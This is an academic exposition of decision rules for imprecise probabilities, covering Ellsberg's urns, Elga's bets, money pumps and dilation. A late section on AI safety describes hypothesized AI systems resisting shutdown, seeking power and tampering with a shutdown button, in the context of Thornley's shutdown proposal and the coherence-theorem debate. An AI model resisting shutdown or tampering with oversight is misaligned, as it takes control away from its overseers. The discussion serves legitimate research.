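An agent with a credal set needs a decision rule as well as beliefs, because coherence leaves some choices open. If the agent's lower and upper probabilities for rain are 0.40 and 0.50, coherence does not settle whether it should buy a bet on rain at 0.45, sell one or do neither. It also does not settle which of two bets to take when each has the higher expected value under some distributions in the set. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley treats the problem as picking a choice function, which takes a menu of options and returns those the agent may choose.

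### Four decision rules

As before, L(*f*) and U(*f*) are the lowest and highest expected values of *f* over the credal set.

- Maximin chooses the option with the highest L(*f*).
- Interval dominance rejects *f* if some option *g* on the menu has L(*g*) > U(*f*), so that the worst expected value of *g* exceeds the best expected value of *f*.
- Maximality rejects *f* if some option *g* has L(*g* − *f*) > 0, so that *g* has a higher expected value than *f* under every distribution in the set.
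- E-admissibility keeps *f* if at least one distribution in the set gives it an expected value as high as that of any option on the menu.

With only one distribution in the set, all four rules amount to maximising expected utility. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example that shows how the rules can disagree. Suppose the probability of rain is between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent may take a bet that pays 1 if it rains, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, or a sure 0.4.

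| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 0.25 | 0.75 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| Bet on no rain | 0.25 | 0.75 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| Sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Maximin, maximality, interval dominance |

Maximin picks the sure 0.4, the one option that E-admissibility rules out. Whatever the probability of rain, one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5, so no distribution makes 0.4 the best choice. Maximality allows it because it compares options two at a time. The bet on rain is worth less than 0.4 when the probability of rain is below 0.4, and the bet on no rain is worth less than 0.4 when it is above 0.6, so neither bet beats the sure payment under every distribution. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, maximality lets a different distribution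 support an option against each alternative, while E-admissibility requires a single distribution that supports it against all of them.

The agent could also toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. It would then have an even chance of holding the winning bet whatever the weather, so the toss is worth 0.5 under every distribution. Once the toss is an option, all four rules reject the sure 0.4. Schervish and colleagues also re-derive Walley's general result that maximality and E-admissibility agree if the credal set is closed and the agent may randomise freely among its options.

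Interval dominance is the most permissive of the four rules. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) considers a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One option pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails. The first has the higher expected value at every allowed probability, so maximality rejects the second. Interval dominance keeps the second because its expected value could be as high as 2.78, and no available option has a minimum expected value above 2.35. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) suggests applying interval dominance first when there are many options, since every option it removes would also fail maximality and E-admissibility.

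These rules also correct the mistake of Smith's agent, which judged its tickets one at a time and did worse than the precise agent whatever the outcome. If the agent compares complete purchases instead, maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject the purchase it made. Interval dominance alone would allow that purchase, because the two purchases' ranges of expected values overlap. Troffaes avoids this by first discarding any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

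### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people don't follow Savage's axioms for expected utility and don't want to. In the simplest, one urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another holds 50 of each. A person wins $100 by drawing a ball of the colour they bet on. Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But whether they have to bet on red or on black, most prefer to draw from the 50-50 urn.

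No single probability is consistent with both preferences. Let *p* be the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the 50-50 urn for red means that *p* is less than 1/2. Preferring it for black means that 1 − *p* is less than 1/2, so *p* is more than 1/2. A Bayesian who considered the urns equally good could break the tie by picking the 50-50 urn both times, but the people Ellsberg questioned were not breaking ties. He reports that even after a sample of two red and two black balls from the unknown urn, people will pay much less to draw from it than from the 50-50 urn.

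Maximin reproduces the pattern. If the prize has a utility of 1 and the agent's probability for red in the unknown urn ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, both bets on that urn have a lowest expected value of 0.25, while both bets on the 50-50 urn have an expected value of 0.5. Maximality and E-admissibility allow the same choices, but they do not predict the pattern, because they would also allow someone to choose the unknown urn every time.

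Maximin has to compare the lowest expected values of the options. A rule based only on payoffs would rank all four bets equally, since each pays either $0 or $100, and Ellsberg rejected such rules for that reason. His own proposal was milder than maximin, because he thought many people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without expecting the worst. His rule takes a weighted average of an option's expected value under the best estimate and its lowest expected value over all the distributions the person finds reasonable. The estimate gets more weight the more the person trusts it.

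Suppose the best estimate of the probability of red is 0.5, every composition of the urn seems reasonable, and the two parts of the average have equal weight. A bet on red is then worth half of 0.5 plus half of 0, which is 0.25. Maximin gives the same value if the credal set runs from 0.25 to 0.75. In general, Ellsberg's rule is equivalent to maximin over a smaller credal set that lies closer to the best estimate. A maximin agent therefore doesn't have to plan for an urn with no red balls just because one is possible.

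A minority of Ellsberg's respondents preferred the unknown urn for both colours. Maximax, which ranks options by their highest expected value, can produce that pattern, but neither maximin nor a single probability can.

### The axioms behind maximin

Ellsberg's rule had no axioms behind it. In 1989 two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences maximin describes. Their options are acts, which assign a lottery with known probabilities to each state. A mixture of two acts gives the agent one act with some known probability and the other act otherwise. The axioms are:

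1. Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive.
2. Certainty-independence: the agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when it prefers a mixture of *f* and *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*, for every constant act *h*, meaning one that gives the same lottery in every state.
3. Continuity: if *f* is better than *g* and *g* is better than *h*, then some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and some other mixture of them is worse.
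4. Monotonicity: if *f* gives a lottery at least as good as that of *g* in every state, then *f* is at least as good as *g*.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between *f* and *g*, any mixture of the two is at least as good as *f*.
6. Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent among all acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a credal set *C* such that it finds *f* at least as good as *g* exactly when

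min over P in *C* of E_P[*u*(*f*)] ≥ min over P in *C* of E_P[*u*(*g*)].

The sixth axiom makes *C* unique, so the agent's choices alone determine which probabilities belong to it, just as they determine a single probability under Savage's axioms.

The standard independence axiom is certainty-independence without the restriction to constant acts. The urns show why someone might want the restriction. Let *f* be a bet on red from the unknown urn and *g* a bet on black from it, and suppose the agent is indifferent between them. Mixing *g* with itself gives *g*, so full independence requires the agent to be indifferent between *g* and a fair coin toss between *f* and *g*. But the two bets hedge each other, so the toss wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, and an agent that distrusts the unknown urn will prefer the toss. Mixing with a constant act provides no hedge, so this agent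 can still satisfy certainty-independence.

Uncertainty aversion then requires that hedging between two equally good acts is never worse than choosing either one. Maximax satisfies all the other axioms but violates this one. With probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75, an agent using maximax values each bet on the unknown urn at 0.75 but a coin toss between them at 0.5. Despite its name, the axiom allows an agent to be neutral toward uncertainty. It is satisfied by a precise Bayesian, who values a mixture of two equally good acts the same as either act.

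In the proof, uncertainty aversion gives the inequality L(*f* + *g*) ≥ L(*f*) + L(*g*), which Walley derived from the sum axiom for desirable gambles. Both theories therefore arrive at a coherent lower prevision, but they use it differently. Walley's agent treats L(*f*) as a buying price and prefers *f* to *g* only if L(*f* − *g*) is positive. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent ranks all options by L. The difference comes from their weak-order axiom. That axiom is a strong assumption for an agent that lacks the evidence to settle on one probability, since it may also lack the evidence to rank its options.

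### Complete and incomplete preferences

Ellsberg showed that the urn choices violate at least one of two principles in Savage's theory. One is that the agent can rank all its options. The other is the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two actions must not depend on their outcomes in states where those outcomes are the same. Maximin keeps the complete ranking but gives up full independence, which is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for mixtures of actions.

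The rain example shows a drawback of maximin. A maximin agent prefers the sure 0.4 to either bet, but prefers a coin toss between the bets to the sure 0.4. An agent that follows E-admissibility never chooses a mixture of two options it would reject individually. If neither option is best under any distribution in its set, a mixture of them isn't either, because the mixture's expected value always lies between theirs.

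Under E-admissibility, the agent instead has no ranking of the options. When the only options are the sure 0.4 and the bet on rain, the agent may take the sure payment, but it may not once the bet on no rain is added. Maximality ranks some pairs of options but leaves others incomparable.

Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If an agent were indifferent between the bets on rain and no rain, adding 0.01 to the payoff of one would make the agent prefer that bet. Under maximality or E-admissibility, the agent could still choose either. Troffaes points out that these rules narrow the choice as the credal set shrinks, whereas maximin usually picks a single option even when the agent knows nothing. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives axioms for choice functions that single out E-admissibility and others that single out maximality.

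An agent that must act still needs a way to choose among permitted options. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who developed E-admissibility, added further tests, including one for security against bad outcomes. If the agent chooses the permitted option whose lowest expected value is highest, it picks the 50-50 urn in both of Ellsberg's choices, so it can reproduce his pattern without ranking every option by maximin.

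Schervish and colleagues prove that an agent using maximin, maximality or E-admissibility cannot suffer a sure loss from a finite set of bets if, under its rule, it prefers each bet to not betting. The proof is essentially the same as the one showing that no coherent agent can be Dutch-booked by bets offered all at once. The result does not cover bets that a rule merely permits. For example, the agent with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50 for rain loses 0.06 if it buys a bet at 0.48 and sells the same bet at 0.42. If it compares each offer separately with not betting, it declines both under maximin, because each has a lowest expected value of −0.08. Maximality and E-admissibility permit it to accept either offer, and therefore both.

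An agent with incomplete preferences is open to money pumps, in which a series of permitted trades leaves it worse off. The usual argument against maximin is that it violates independence. Schervish and colleagues note that, as a result, an agent that uses it can be incoherent in some problems where it makes several choices in sequence.

### What a precise Bayesian can reply

A precise Bayesian can represent doubt about the unknown urn without a credal set. The agent assigns a probability to each possible number of red balls, from 0 to 100, and averages over them. If all 101 numbers are equally likely, the probability of red is 0.5, and any other weights that treat the colours symmetrically give the same answer. Because the second-order distribution reduces to this single probability, the agent values a bet on the unknown urn exactly as much as the same bet on the 50-50 urn.

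Ellsberg accepted much of this, and was willing to assume that people can always weigh the possible distributions and arrive at one composite. But he thought a person could then judge how much confidence to place in all this information. That judgement could not be another likelihood, since the composite would already include any evidence about likelihoods. This may describe what his respondents were thinking, but it does not show that low confidence ought to make a bet less valuable.

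A better answer is that the second-order weights need grounds too. If someone filled the urn by tossing a fair coin for the colour of each ball, the probability of red on the first draw would also be 0.5. But if the agent drew twice, returning the ball in between, the probability of two reds would be about 0.25, compared with about 0.34 if all 101 compositions were equally likely. Symmetry between the colours doesn't determine which figure to use. It doesn't even require a probability of 0.5 on the first draw, because a credal set running from 0.25 to 0.75 is also symmetric between red and black. The Bayesian can fairly ask what justifies the endpoints 0.25 and 0.75, and an imprecise theorist has no general answer, although a range is a weaker claim than a single number.

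Another reply is that Ellsberg's respondents were making a mistake that they would correct if they understood the axioms. Some of the economists he questioned, including Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, did not violate the axioms. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa did, but felt guilty and went back to the analysis. Others, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking them over. Ellsberg questioned colleagues informally, so their answers are weak evidence of how common the preference is. But they show that someone can understand the axioms and still reject what they imply, so it is hard to call the preference a mistake without a further argument.

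Someone who could choose the colour could toss a coin for it and have an even chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it contained. Ellsberg noted that his questions ruled this out by fixing the colour in advance. A maximin agent also values the toss at 0.5, and would be indifferent between the urns if it could commit to the result. It prefers the 50-50 urn only when it cannot hedge in this way.

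A Bayesian can also explain these choices by the agent's distrust of whoever offers the bets. Ellsberg imagined a subject wondering whether the experimenter had rigged the urn and what other bets were coming. Suppose the agent suspects that the experimenter will always name the scarcer colour. It might then give red a probability of 0.40 when offered a bet on red, and black a probability of 0.40 when offered a bet on black. These probabilities are consistent because each is conditional on a different offer, and they lead a precise agent to choose the 50-50 urn both times. This explanation is harder to defend if the agent knows that it will face both offers on the same urn, since at most one colour can be scarcer.

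Letting people choose which colour to bet on is a cleaner test, because the experimenter then cannot rig the urn against them. The economist William Fellner did this in 1961 with decks of cards, and most of his subjects still preferred the deck whose composition they knew. This result counts against suspicion as the whole explanation, but it is also a problem for maximin, because the subjects could have given themselves an even chance with the unknown deck by tossing a coin to choose the colour. Ellsberg objected that Fellner had not encouraged his subjects to deliberate, so their choices might not reflect a considered standard.

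Some critics doubt that ambiguity aversion is a rational response to ignorance. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature has failed to show that it is, but he does not return to a single probability. He argues that a rational agent facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices, and that what counts as robust depends on the other options available. Such an agent will break the usual rules of consistent choice, which Nehring thinks is legitimate. He calls ambiguity aversion a "semi-rational" response that appears only if we insist on those rules anyway.

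## Whether a series of bets can exploit an imprecise agent

Coherence protects an agent against bets offered all at once, provided its prices commit it to accepting each of them. But most bets arrive one at a time. A precise agent with fixed probabilities can safely judge them separately, while an agent with a credal set may refuse each of two bets on its own even though it would accept them as a pair. In the examples below, the agent learns nothing relevant to the uncertain event between offers.

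### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument that uses a series of bets to defend precise probabilities is in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). In its example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The question is how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent cannot answer with a range, such as 0.1 to 0.8, even though a range is a tempting answer.

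Let H be the uncertain event. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent accepts or rejects A and is then immediately offered B. It knows all this in advance, its opinion about H does not change, and its utility is linear in dollars.

| Bets taken | Payoff if H | Payoff if not H | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
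| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Elga's argument has three premises:

1. If a rational agent can have imprecise probabilities, there must be an acceptable rule for how they constrain its choices.
2. In this situation, a rational agent takes at least one of the bets, because taking both is better than taking neither whether or not H is true.
3. No acceptable rule for imprecise probabilities guarantees that the agent will do so.

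A precise agent automatically satisfies the second premise. Bet A has a positive expected value if its probability for H is below 0.6, and bet B does if that probability is above 0.4, so at least one of them is always favorable.

Elga supports the third premise by going through the available rules. Permissive rules such as Levi's allow the agent to refuse each bet, and therefore both. Levi accepted this consequence because he thought that forbidding it would make an agent's probability judgements too rigid over time. Elga finds the consequence absurd, but admits he has no further argument and can only ask readers to imagine such an agent vividly.

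A stricter rule would have the agent bet as if its probability were the midpoint of its range, here 0.45. It would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too thin to support an exact probability is also too thin to support an exact price. A worse problem is that the midpoint rule can lead to a sure loss, as Walley's football example shows. The ranges for a win, a draw and a loss have midpoints of about 0.417, 0.375 and 0.167. An agent that applies the rule to one bet at a time will sell bets on the three results for 0.42, 0.38 and 0.17. It collects 0.97 and must pay out 1 whatever the result.

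That leaves rules that tie the agent's later choices to its earlier ones. Under one such rule, refusing A narrows the agent's range for H to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it will then want B. But if choices could change probabilities this way, putting on a rain poncho could make an agent confident that it will rain, although its choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Other rules would require an agent that refuses A to plan to accept B, or would count it as irrational if it refuses both, even though either refusal alone is fine. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once Sally has refused A, taking or refusing B has exactly the same consequences as if nobody had offered her A. He concludes that rationality cannot require her to take B after refusing A, yet leave her free to refuse B if A was never offered.

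Like Smith's agent with its tickets, an agent that refuses both bets forgoes a sure gain, here 5, but suffers no sure loss, because it ends no poorer than it began. Nobody profits from the refusal either, since whoever offers the bets pays out 5 if the agent takes both and collects nothing if it refuses. Refusing is still a mistake by the agent's own standards, because it can see in advance that taking both bets would leave it better off in every state. But the mistake is wasteful, and calling the agent exploitable would be misleading.

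### What foresight changes

Elga counts maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. A maximin agent will refuse both if it judges each bet alone, because their lowest expected values are −5 and −7.5. It will not refuse both if it looks ahead and judges each choice by its total winnings.

If the agent has already taken A when it is offered B, refusing B leaves it with a lowest expected value of −5, while taking B guarantees it 5, so it takes B. If it has refused A, taking B has a lowest expected value of −7.5 and refusing B is worth 0, so it refuses B. When offered A, the agent can therefore foresee that taking A will lead to a guaranteed 5 and refusing A will lead to 0. It takes both bets, although it would have refused A if A were the only bet.

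Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. The agent works out what it would do at each later point, starting from the end, and picks its present action accordingly. Sally's case is not an objection to it. After refusing A, the maximin agent treats B exactly as it would if it had never been offered A. It treats B differently only when it already holds A, in which case B turns a risky position into a certain gain. A precise agent would value B the same whether or not it held A, but that follows from maximising expected value, not just from caring only about money.

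Foresight helps an agent less if it uses maximality or E-admissibility. Once it has refused A, either rule allows it to take or refuse B, so it cannot predict which it will do. It may therefore refuse A, knowing that B will be offered, and then refuse B as well. Levi's optional security test would prevent this by making the later choices predictable. The agent would expect to take B if it had taken A and to refuse B otherwise, so it would take both.

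Elga's paper drew several replies. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that he relies on overly strong assumptions about rational choice, and that without them an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, reads Elga as defending a principle about sequences of choices and claiming that precise models satisfy it but no promising imprecise model does. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich defend maximin against Elga.

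The maximin calculation counts against Elga's claim about imprecise models, at least for his own pair of bets. The principle that a rational agent should not refuse both bets is harder to give up, because an agent that knowingly passes up a certain gain of 5 has done badly, even if each refusal was permissible.

### Options the agent cannot compare

An agent that cannot rank its options can also accept trades that together guarantee a loss. Suppose its probability for rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and it starts with a sure 0.50. An opponent offers to exchange the 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and then to exchange the bet for a sure 0.49. The bet's expected value may be above or below either sum, so maximality and E-admissibility permit both trades. If the agent makes both, it ends up 0.01 poorer whether or not it rains.

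The opponent can repeat this money pump, trading the bet for the agent's 0.49 and then buying it back for 0.48, until the agent is down to 0.30. Any lower sum is worse than the bet under every distribution in the credal set, so the agent will keep the bet. A maximin agent never makes the first trade, because it values the bet at 0.30 and keeps its 0.50.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses this kind of pump in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and credits its structure to Ruth Chang. He points out that it is non-forcing, meaning that the agent's preferences allow every trade but do not require it to make them all. He proposes a policy that blocks the pump, under which the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up 0.50 for the bet must then refuse to trade the bet for 0.49.

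This policy would be less attractive if it sometimes required the agent to act against its preferences. Thornley proves that this never happens if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, and it prefers Y. The policy could make it take Z only if Y were worse than X. Then Z would be worse than X too, and an agent with foresight would not have turned down X to choose between two worse options.

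Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a general choice rule. It builds on a rule for incomplete preferences that Richard Bradley proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent following Petersen's rule considers the plans that are still open and acceptable to it, and discards any that another plan strictly dominated at an earlier stage.

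He first shows that even an agent with no foresight is safe from forcing pumps when outcomes are certain, provided none of its strict preferences is part of a cycle. With the new rule, an agent that looks ahead also avoids losses and missed gains that its preferences merely permit. This holds for a sophisticated agent, and under certain conditions for a naive one, which picks its favourite plan at each step without asking whether it will follow through. Sophisticated choice with Bradley's original rule does not guarantee that an agent avoids these losses and missed gains.

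Petersen's theorems assume precise beliefs, so the gaps in preference come from the agent's values rather than from a credal set. The theorems extend easily to imprecise beliefs when the agent learns nothing between bets, because every plan for such a series amounts to a single gamble. An agent that picks a plan maximality allows and keeps to it cannot end up with a gamble that some other available plan beats in every state.

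The drawback is that the agent has to remember what it declined. Suppose two agents have the same credal set, hold the same bet on rain, and are both offered 0.49 for it. The first gave up 0.50 for its bet, so it must refuse. The second got its bet for free, so it may accept. An agent's beliefs and present options therefore no longer determine what it may do, which is what Elga objected to in Sally's case. The best reply is that neither agent has a preference between the bet and 0.49, so consulting the past is a harmless way to choose. Even an agent convinced by Sally's case would lose nothing by following this policy in these bets.

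The record can also become long, because the agent may forget a declined option once it has declined a better one but must remember every declined option that it cannot compare with the others. If it knows all the offers in advance, it only needs to remember its plan. An opponent who can erase the agent's memory can use the money pump against it again.

### Whether the agent becomes precise in practice

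John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a different objection to the defence in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments, or modify themselves, in ways that complete those preferences. If so, the agent would avoid the pump only by losing the incomplete preferences that the defence was meant to protect.

Wentworth raised a similar point in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. As he understands Petersen's rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that a choice does not reveal a preference. An agent that takes B over A and a slightly improved A might take the improved A the next time it sees the same menu, whereas an agent that strictly preferred B would not.

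Both descriptions fit the rain example. An agent that trades 0.50 for the bet and then refuses 0.49 acts like a precise agent whose probability for rain is 0.6. The two differ only when they face a new series of offers, in which the imprecise agent may keep the 0.50. Wentworth's objection is therefore stronger for an agent that foresees every offer it will get, since it chooses a plan only once. Petersen proves that if the agent discovers new options along the way, its earlier choices can close some of its preference gaps but not all. If every option is comparable to all the options in its own group and to no others, at least one option from each group stays open.

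Their interest in the question comes from AI safety. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful without resisting shutdown. He hopes that an agent with no preference between being shut down earlier and later will not give up anything to influence which happens. Wentworth worries that such an agent might settle on a plan that involves tampering with the shutdown button and then carry it out. Petersen agrees that his own rule would not prevent this by itself, and says that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements for that reason.

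### A pump for agents that rank everything

Maximin ranks every option, so the pump from 0.50 to 0.49 does not work against an agent that follows it. But maximin violates the independence axiom, which makes the agent vulnerable to a different pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines whether money pumps can show that rational preferences conform to expected utility theory, including independence. His agents know the whole decision problem in advance, so their losses do not result from unexpected offers.

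In a version for maximin, the agent's probability for rain ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and it holds a ticket that depends on a fair coin. On heads, the ticket becomes a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and on tails, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. Before the toss, the ticket is worth 0.5 under every distribution, like the earlier coin toss between the same two bets.

If the coin lands heads, the agent's ticket becomes a bet on rain, and an opponent will offer a sure 0.4 for it. The coin carries no information about the weather, so the bet's lowest expected value will be 0.25 and the agent will accept. A sophisticated agent foresees this. Unless it acts now, it will end up with a sure 0.4 if the coin lands heads and a bet on no rain if it lands tails, a position whose lowest expected value is 0.325. The opponent offers to cancel the later offer for a fee of 0.1. The agent pays, because the ticket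 minus the fee is worth 0.4, which is more than 0.325.

The agent could have kept the ticket without paying anything by turning down both offers. Instead, it is 0.1 poorer in every state, even though it strictly preferred each step it took. The series is therefore more damaging than Elga's bets, where the agent only missed a gain. It is also more damaging than the pump for incomparable options, which works only if the agent chooses carelessly among permitted trades. Any fee below 0.175 would have worked.

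An agent without foresight refuses to pay the fee, but another series of bets can exploit it. Suppose it starts with the position that the sophisticated agent wanted to avoid, plus a bonus of 0.05, for a total value of 0.375. It trades this for the coin ticket, worth 0.5. If the coin lands heads, it swaps the bet on rain for 0.4. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent ends up with its starting position but loses the bonus.

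These series follow two constructions in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026). The paper's result extends well beyond maximin, to agents that rank all their options and prefer bets for and against one event to the corresponding bets on a more ambiguous event, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did with the urns. It also assumes that the agent ignores states its evidence has ruled out, and that a small enough penalty never reverses a strict preference. In this general version, the news that arrives between choices, unlike the coin's result, bears on the ambiguous event. An earlier proof by Teddy Seidenfeld (1988) needed lotteries with known probabilities and a stronger form of backward induction.

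Ellsberg claimed that choices like those of his respondents need not amount to "throwing away utility". Elga and Gustafsson reply that under very general conditions such choices do. They acknowledge that concluding that exploitable agents are irrational requires more support, including a proof that agents without such preferences are safe from exploitation.

A maximin agent can protect itself by being resolute, which means choosing a plan at the start and carrying it out even if it later prefers something else. It decides to keep the coin ticket, and when the coin lands heads it turns down the 0.4. It pays no fee and loses nothing. But when it refuses the payment, it values the payment at 0.4 and the ticket at only 0.25. The resolute agent with incomplete preferences did not have to act against its preferences in this way, because it had no preference for the 0.49 it refused.

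Philosophers have long disputed whether resoluteness is rational. Elga thinks that, unless an agent minds breaking its plans, a bare rule against doing so is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen point out that agents who keep to their plans can satisfy their desires better. In the coin example, the resolute agent ends up 0.1 richer than the sophisticated one in every state. This is a good reason to design an agent to be resolute, even if it does not show that refusing the 0.4 is rational once the coin has landed.

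### The dispute over coherence theorems

Many writers on AI safety have used results about exploitation to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They say that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose strategies that another available strategy dominates. They argue that advanced systems will avoid dominated strategies and so will act like expected utility maximisers. Some infer from this that such systems will seek power and resist shutdown.

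In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem shows that preferences can be represented by expected utility if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Neither this theorem nor Savage's concerns dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The often-cited complete class theorem does connect undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

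Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited through a series of choices. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already declined. He adds that, as Gustafsson notes, the money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If an advanced agent need not have complete preferences, those arguments do not show that it must satisfy the other three conditions.

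One critic replied in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no cycle of moves makes the agent pay a positive total. Then if the agent would pay to move from one world to a second and from the second to a third, it would have to be compensated to move from the third back to the first. The critic considered this clearly a coherence theorem but conceded that it assumes completeness, because the function gives a price for every pair of worlds. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that an agent maximises expected utility.

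By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left an assumption unstated. The critic argued, fairly, that an English summary of a theorem cannot list every assumption. But omitting completeness is misleading in this debate, because it is the assumption that an agent with a credal set is most likely to reject. Other critics think it is reasonable to expect completeness of a capable system, and ask for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system that lacks it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales favours using several models of advanced AI, and suggests that clarifying what goals a system will develop may sometimes matter more than formalising how it decides.

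Thornley's reply helps only imprecise agents with incomplete preferences. An agent that uses maximality or E-admissibility has incomplete preferences and can adopt his policy without ever acting against those preferences. A maximin agent ranks all its options, so the reply does not cover it, and the money pump against violations of independence applies to it directly. The table shows how each rule performs in the series of bets described above.

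| Decision rule | Judges each offer alone | Looks ahead | Keeps to a plan made at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with one distribution | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Maximin | Forgoes the sure gain from Elga's bets; suffers a sure loss with the coin ticket | Takes both of Elga's bets; suffers a sure loss with the coin ticket | No loss, but must refuse a trade it has come to prefer |
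| Maximality or E-admissibility | May forgo a sure gain or suffer a sure loss, but nothing forces it to | The same, unless a further test settles its later choices | No loss |
| Interval dominance | May forgo a sure gain or suffer a sure loss, but nothing forces it to | The same | No loss in these series, but with de Finetti and Savage's tickets it may pick a plan that another beats in every state |

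## What goes wrong when a credal set is updated

When a precise agent learns that an event B has happened, it replaces its distribution P with P(· | B). Under the usual rule for a credal set, the agent conditions every distribution in the set on B, discarding only those that gave B probability zero. The new set therefore includes the conditioned versions of even those distributions that gave B a very low probability.

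Walley reached nearly the same rule through prices. His generalized Bayes rule sets the agent's updated lower prevision for a gamble *f* at the number μ that satisfies

L(1_B · (*f* − μ)) = 0,

where 1_B equals 1 if B happens and 0 otherwise. The gamble in the formula is a purchase of *f* at price μ that is void unless B happens, and the rule picks the price at which its lowest expected value is exactly zero. As Miranda explains, if the lower probability of B is positive, only one μ fits, and it equals the lowest expected value of *f* after the agent has conditioned every distribution in its set.

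Miranda's example is a race between three horses, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose lower probabilities of winning are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3. The lower probabilities are 0.4 for "*a* or *b*", 0.6 for "*a* or *c*" and 0.7 for "*b* or *c*", so the upper probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then learns that *c* is out. The distribution least favourable to *a* gives it 0.1 and gives *b* 0.4, so the new lower probability of *a* is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Walley's formula gives the same value. Under that distribution, a bet on *a* at a price of 0.2, void if *c* wins, gains 0.8 with probability 0.1 and loses 0.2 with probability 0.4, which averages to zero. The same reasoning gives *b* a lower probability of about 0.45, so the range for *a*, which was 0.1 to 0.3, is now 0.2 to about 0.55.

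The agent sets the price μ before it knows whether B has happened. To conclude that it will pay the same price after learning B, Walley needs a further assumption, the updating principle. If the agent does pay the same price, it stays protected against Dutch books as it learns, at least when there are finitely many possible pieces of news and each has positive lower probability. The argument is the same as for bets offered all at once, except that the later bets are valued under P conditioned on the news. Conditioning every distribution keeps the agent's prices coherent, but it can change the agent's opinions and choices in strange ways.

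### Dilation

Suppose an agent knows nothing about whether a certain small company will make a profit this year, so its probability for that event, E, runs from 0 to 1. It also has a fair coin, which has no connection with the company. Let M be the event that the coin matches E: either the coin lands heads and the company makes a profit, or it lands tails and the company doesn't. If E has probability *p*, then M has probability

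½ · *p* + ½ · (1 − *p*) = ½.

The *p* cancels, so every distribution in the set gives M a probability of exactly 1/2. If the coin lands heads, M is true if and only if the company makes a profit, so the probability of M becomes *p*. If it lands tails, the probability becomes 1 − *p*. Both can be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent knows before the toss that it will go from an exact probability for M to no opinion about it.

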